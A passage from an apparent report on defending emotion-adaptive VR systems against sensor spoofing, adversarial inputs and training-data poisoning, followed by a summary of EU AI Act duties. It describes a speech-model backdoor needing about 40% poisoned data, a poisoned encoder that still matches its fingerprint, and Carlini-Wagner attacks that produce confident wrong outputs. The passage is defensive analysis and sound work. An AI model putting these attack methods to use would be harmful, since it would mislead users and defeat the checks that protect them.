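Filtering has to happen early. When a 2.6 kHz tone shakes an accelerometer, the false signal can look like slow, ordinary movement once the sensor has taken its readings, and no later filter can separate the two. An electronic filter placed before that step can, because the vibration is still fast. A simple filter with a cut-off frequency f_c lets through this share of a vibration at frequency f:

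1 / √(1 + (f / f_c)²)

A low-pass filter with a cut-off of 100 Hz would leave about 4% of a 2,600 Hz vibration and pass most head movement almost unchanged. The sensor could also average two readings taken half a vibration apart, which is about 0.19 milliseconds for this tone. The false parts of the readings would have opposite signs and cancel out, and the head would hardly have moved between them. Averaging works only if the designers know the frequency. EEG electrodes need the filter even earlier, before the amplifier, because the amplifier turns the radio wave into a slow false brainwave.

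Training data need a record of where they came from. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint for every recording and compare it with the one the supplier published, which would reveal any later change. A match doesn't show that the supplier was honest, because an encoder that was poisoned before it was published will match too. Limiting each contributor's share of the data would help against crude poisoning. The speech backdoor needed about 40% poisoned data to work well against wav2vec 2.0, so if no contributor could supply more than 5%, the attacker would have to control about eight of them.

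The short recordings that some systems make before a session should be checked just as carefully. A system could compare a user's resting heart rate with the rate from earlier sessions and request a new recording if it had changed by 15 beats a minute.

### Limits on how the scene responds

A cap on the scene needs no information about the attack. In the earlier example of a frightened player whose reading was stuck at "calm", the game added five beats a minute of fear on every turn. A cap of two beats per turn changes the rule to

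hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + min( ½ (20 − rₖ), 2 )

where h is the real heart rate above rest and r is the reading. The designers could also limit the total increase to four beats until the player confirms that they want to continue. The table uses the same invented numbers as the earlier example, with the reading stuck at 10.

| Turn | No cap | At most 2 per turn | At most 2 per turn and 4 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
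| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 35 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 40 | 34 | 34 |
| 4 | 45 | 36 | 34 |
| 5 | 50 | 38 | 34 |

The cap per turn only delays the climb to 50, which takes ten more turns instead of four. The limit on the total stops the climb. The formula limits increases but not decreases, so the scene can become gentler at full speed once the readings are accurate again. If that happened on turn 5, the player with both limits would be at 27 on the next turn, and the player with no cap at 35.

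Real software can't set a heart rate, so the designers would have to cap something they control, such as the number of enemies or the height of the lift. The cap would also make the game duller for a player who really was bored. Someone at 5 beats above rest would get an increase of 2 instead of the usual 7.5. The cap also wouldn't help a therapy patient whom the system wrongly classifies as terrified and keeps near the ground.

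Another proposal is to leave the scene alone, or return it to a neutral state, when the recogniser is unsure. In the worked attack on face-tracking values, changes of 0.02 turned the reading from anger to disgust, but the recogniser assigned disgust a probability of only 51%. If the system ignored readings below 60%, the attacker would need changes of about 0.048 to succeed. But the system would also have ignored the correct anger reading, which had a probability of 56% before the attack.

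Confidence is also a poor guide to whether someone has tampered with the data. In *SOUNDBREAK*'s combined attack, nearly all the model's answers became wrong, but its average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. An attacker who uses the Carlini-Wagner method can aim for a confident wrong answer by raising κ. The neutral response should also depend on the scene, because freezing a quiet garden is harmless but freezing the view from the top of a virtual tower can be harmful.

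A stop control doesn't depend on the model's output or confidence. A physical button would be safer than a menu, because malicious software can imitate menus, as the fake home screen in *Inception Attacks* shows. The software should treat a press of the button as proof that the scene was too much, whatever the sensor readings, and start the next session more gently. The control won't help users who don't realise that anything is wrong, such as a trainee whose course has become too easy.

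In therapy, the system could suggest a harder scene and wait for the clinician to approve it. A delay of a few seconds matters little when a patient is moving up a virtual building one floor at a time. The clinician would first have to see the patient or ask them to rate their anxiety, since a false "calm" reading could otherwise lead to both a wrong suggestion and a wrong approval.

### What the EU AI Act requires

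The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others that it classes as high-risk. Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), lists legitimate medical or psychological treatment and common, lawful business practices as outside the ban on manipulation. Properly conducted exposure therapy should therefore fall outside it. A sales offer timed to a player's boredom probably would too, unless it caused serious losses, so the ban gives little protection against small commercial nudges.

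The ban on reading emotions at work and in education is much stricter, because it applies even when no harm is done. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, it covers AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The training rule that Mousavi and colleagues describe, which makes an exercise easier when the learner seems anxious, would be illegal in an EU school or company unless one of those exceptions applied. It is less clear whether practising a dangerous job counts as a safety reason.

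Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities could enforce them from 2 August 2025, but about a year after the bans took effect, none had announced any action.

Most other emotion recognition is high-risk. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes AI systems "intended to be used for emotion recognition". The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives examples close to VR. One is a system that tracks players' posture, faces and gaze to measure excitement or frustration and improve a game. Another is a smart watch that estimates mood from voice and heart rate, even if only the wearer sees the result.

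Detecting a driver's drowsiness does not count as emotion recognition under the Act, because fatigue is a physical state, and neither does counting how often a presenter smiles. By the same reasoning, a model that estimates cybersickness would probably not count, nor would software that merely copies a smile onto an avatar. A game that uses fixed heart-rate thresholds and no trained model may not even count as AI under the Act.

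Providers can exempt some listed systems that do only minor tasks, such as sorting documents, but not systems that profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health or behaviour. An emotion recogniser for an individual user fits that description well, so the exemption is unlikely to apply.

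The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, technical measures must address adversarial examples, poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, which would include a speech encoder with a hidden backdoor. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

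The article sets no minimum accuracy and requires no specific test. A provider could declare 59% accuracy and argue that it was appropriate for a game. The article mentions fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, and such a plan could include a cap or a neutral response. It also requires action against feedback loops, but only in systems that keep learning after release. An adaptive loop with a fixed model could therefore keep frightening a player without falling under that rule.

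These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Systems that are high-risk because of their listed use, including emotion recognition in, for example, a VR game or wellbeing app, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product must comply from 2 August 2028.

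A VR therapy system could fall into the second group if it is a medical device. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *High-risk AI systems* that this route applies only when EU law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. If the therapy system reads emotion, it is also on the list of high-risk uses, and the wording suggests that the earlier date would apply. The start date for transparency duties did not change. Article 50 requires those who use an emotion recogniser to tell the people exposed to it, and Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* confirms that the article has applied since 2 August 2026.

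The amendment exempts systems already on the market before its date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could release an emotion-reading game in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the robustness requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a police force's training software, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
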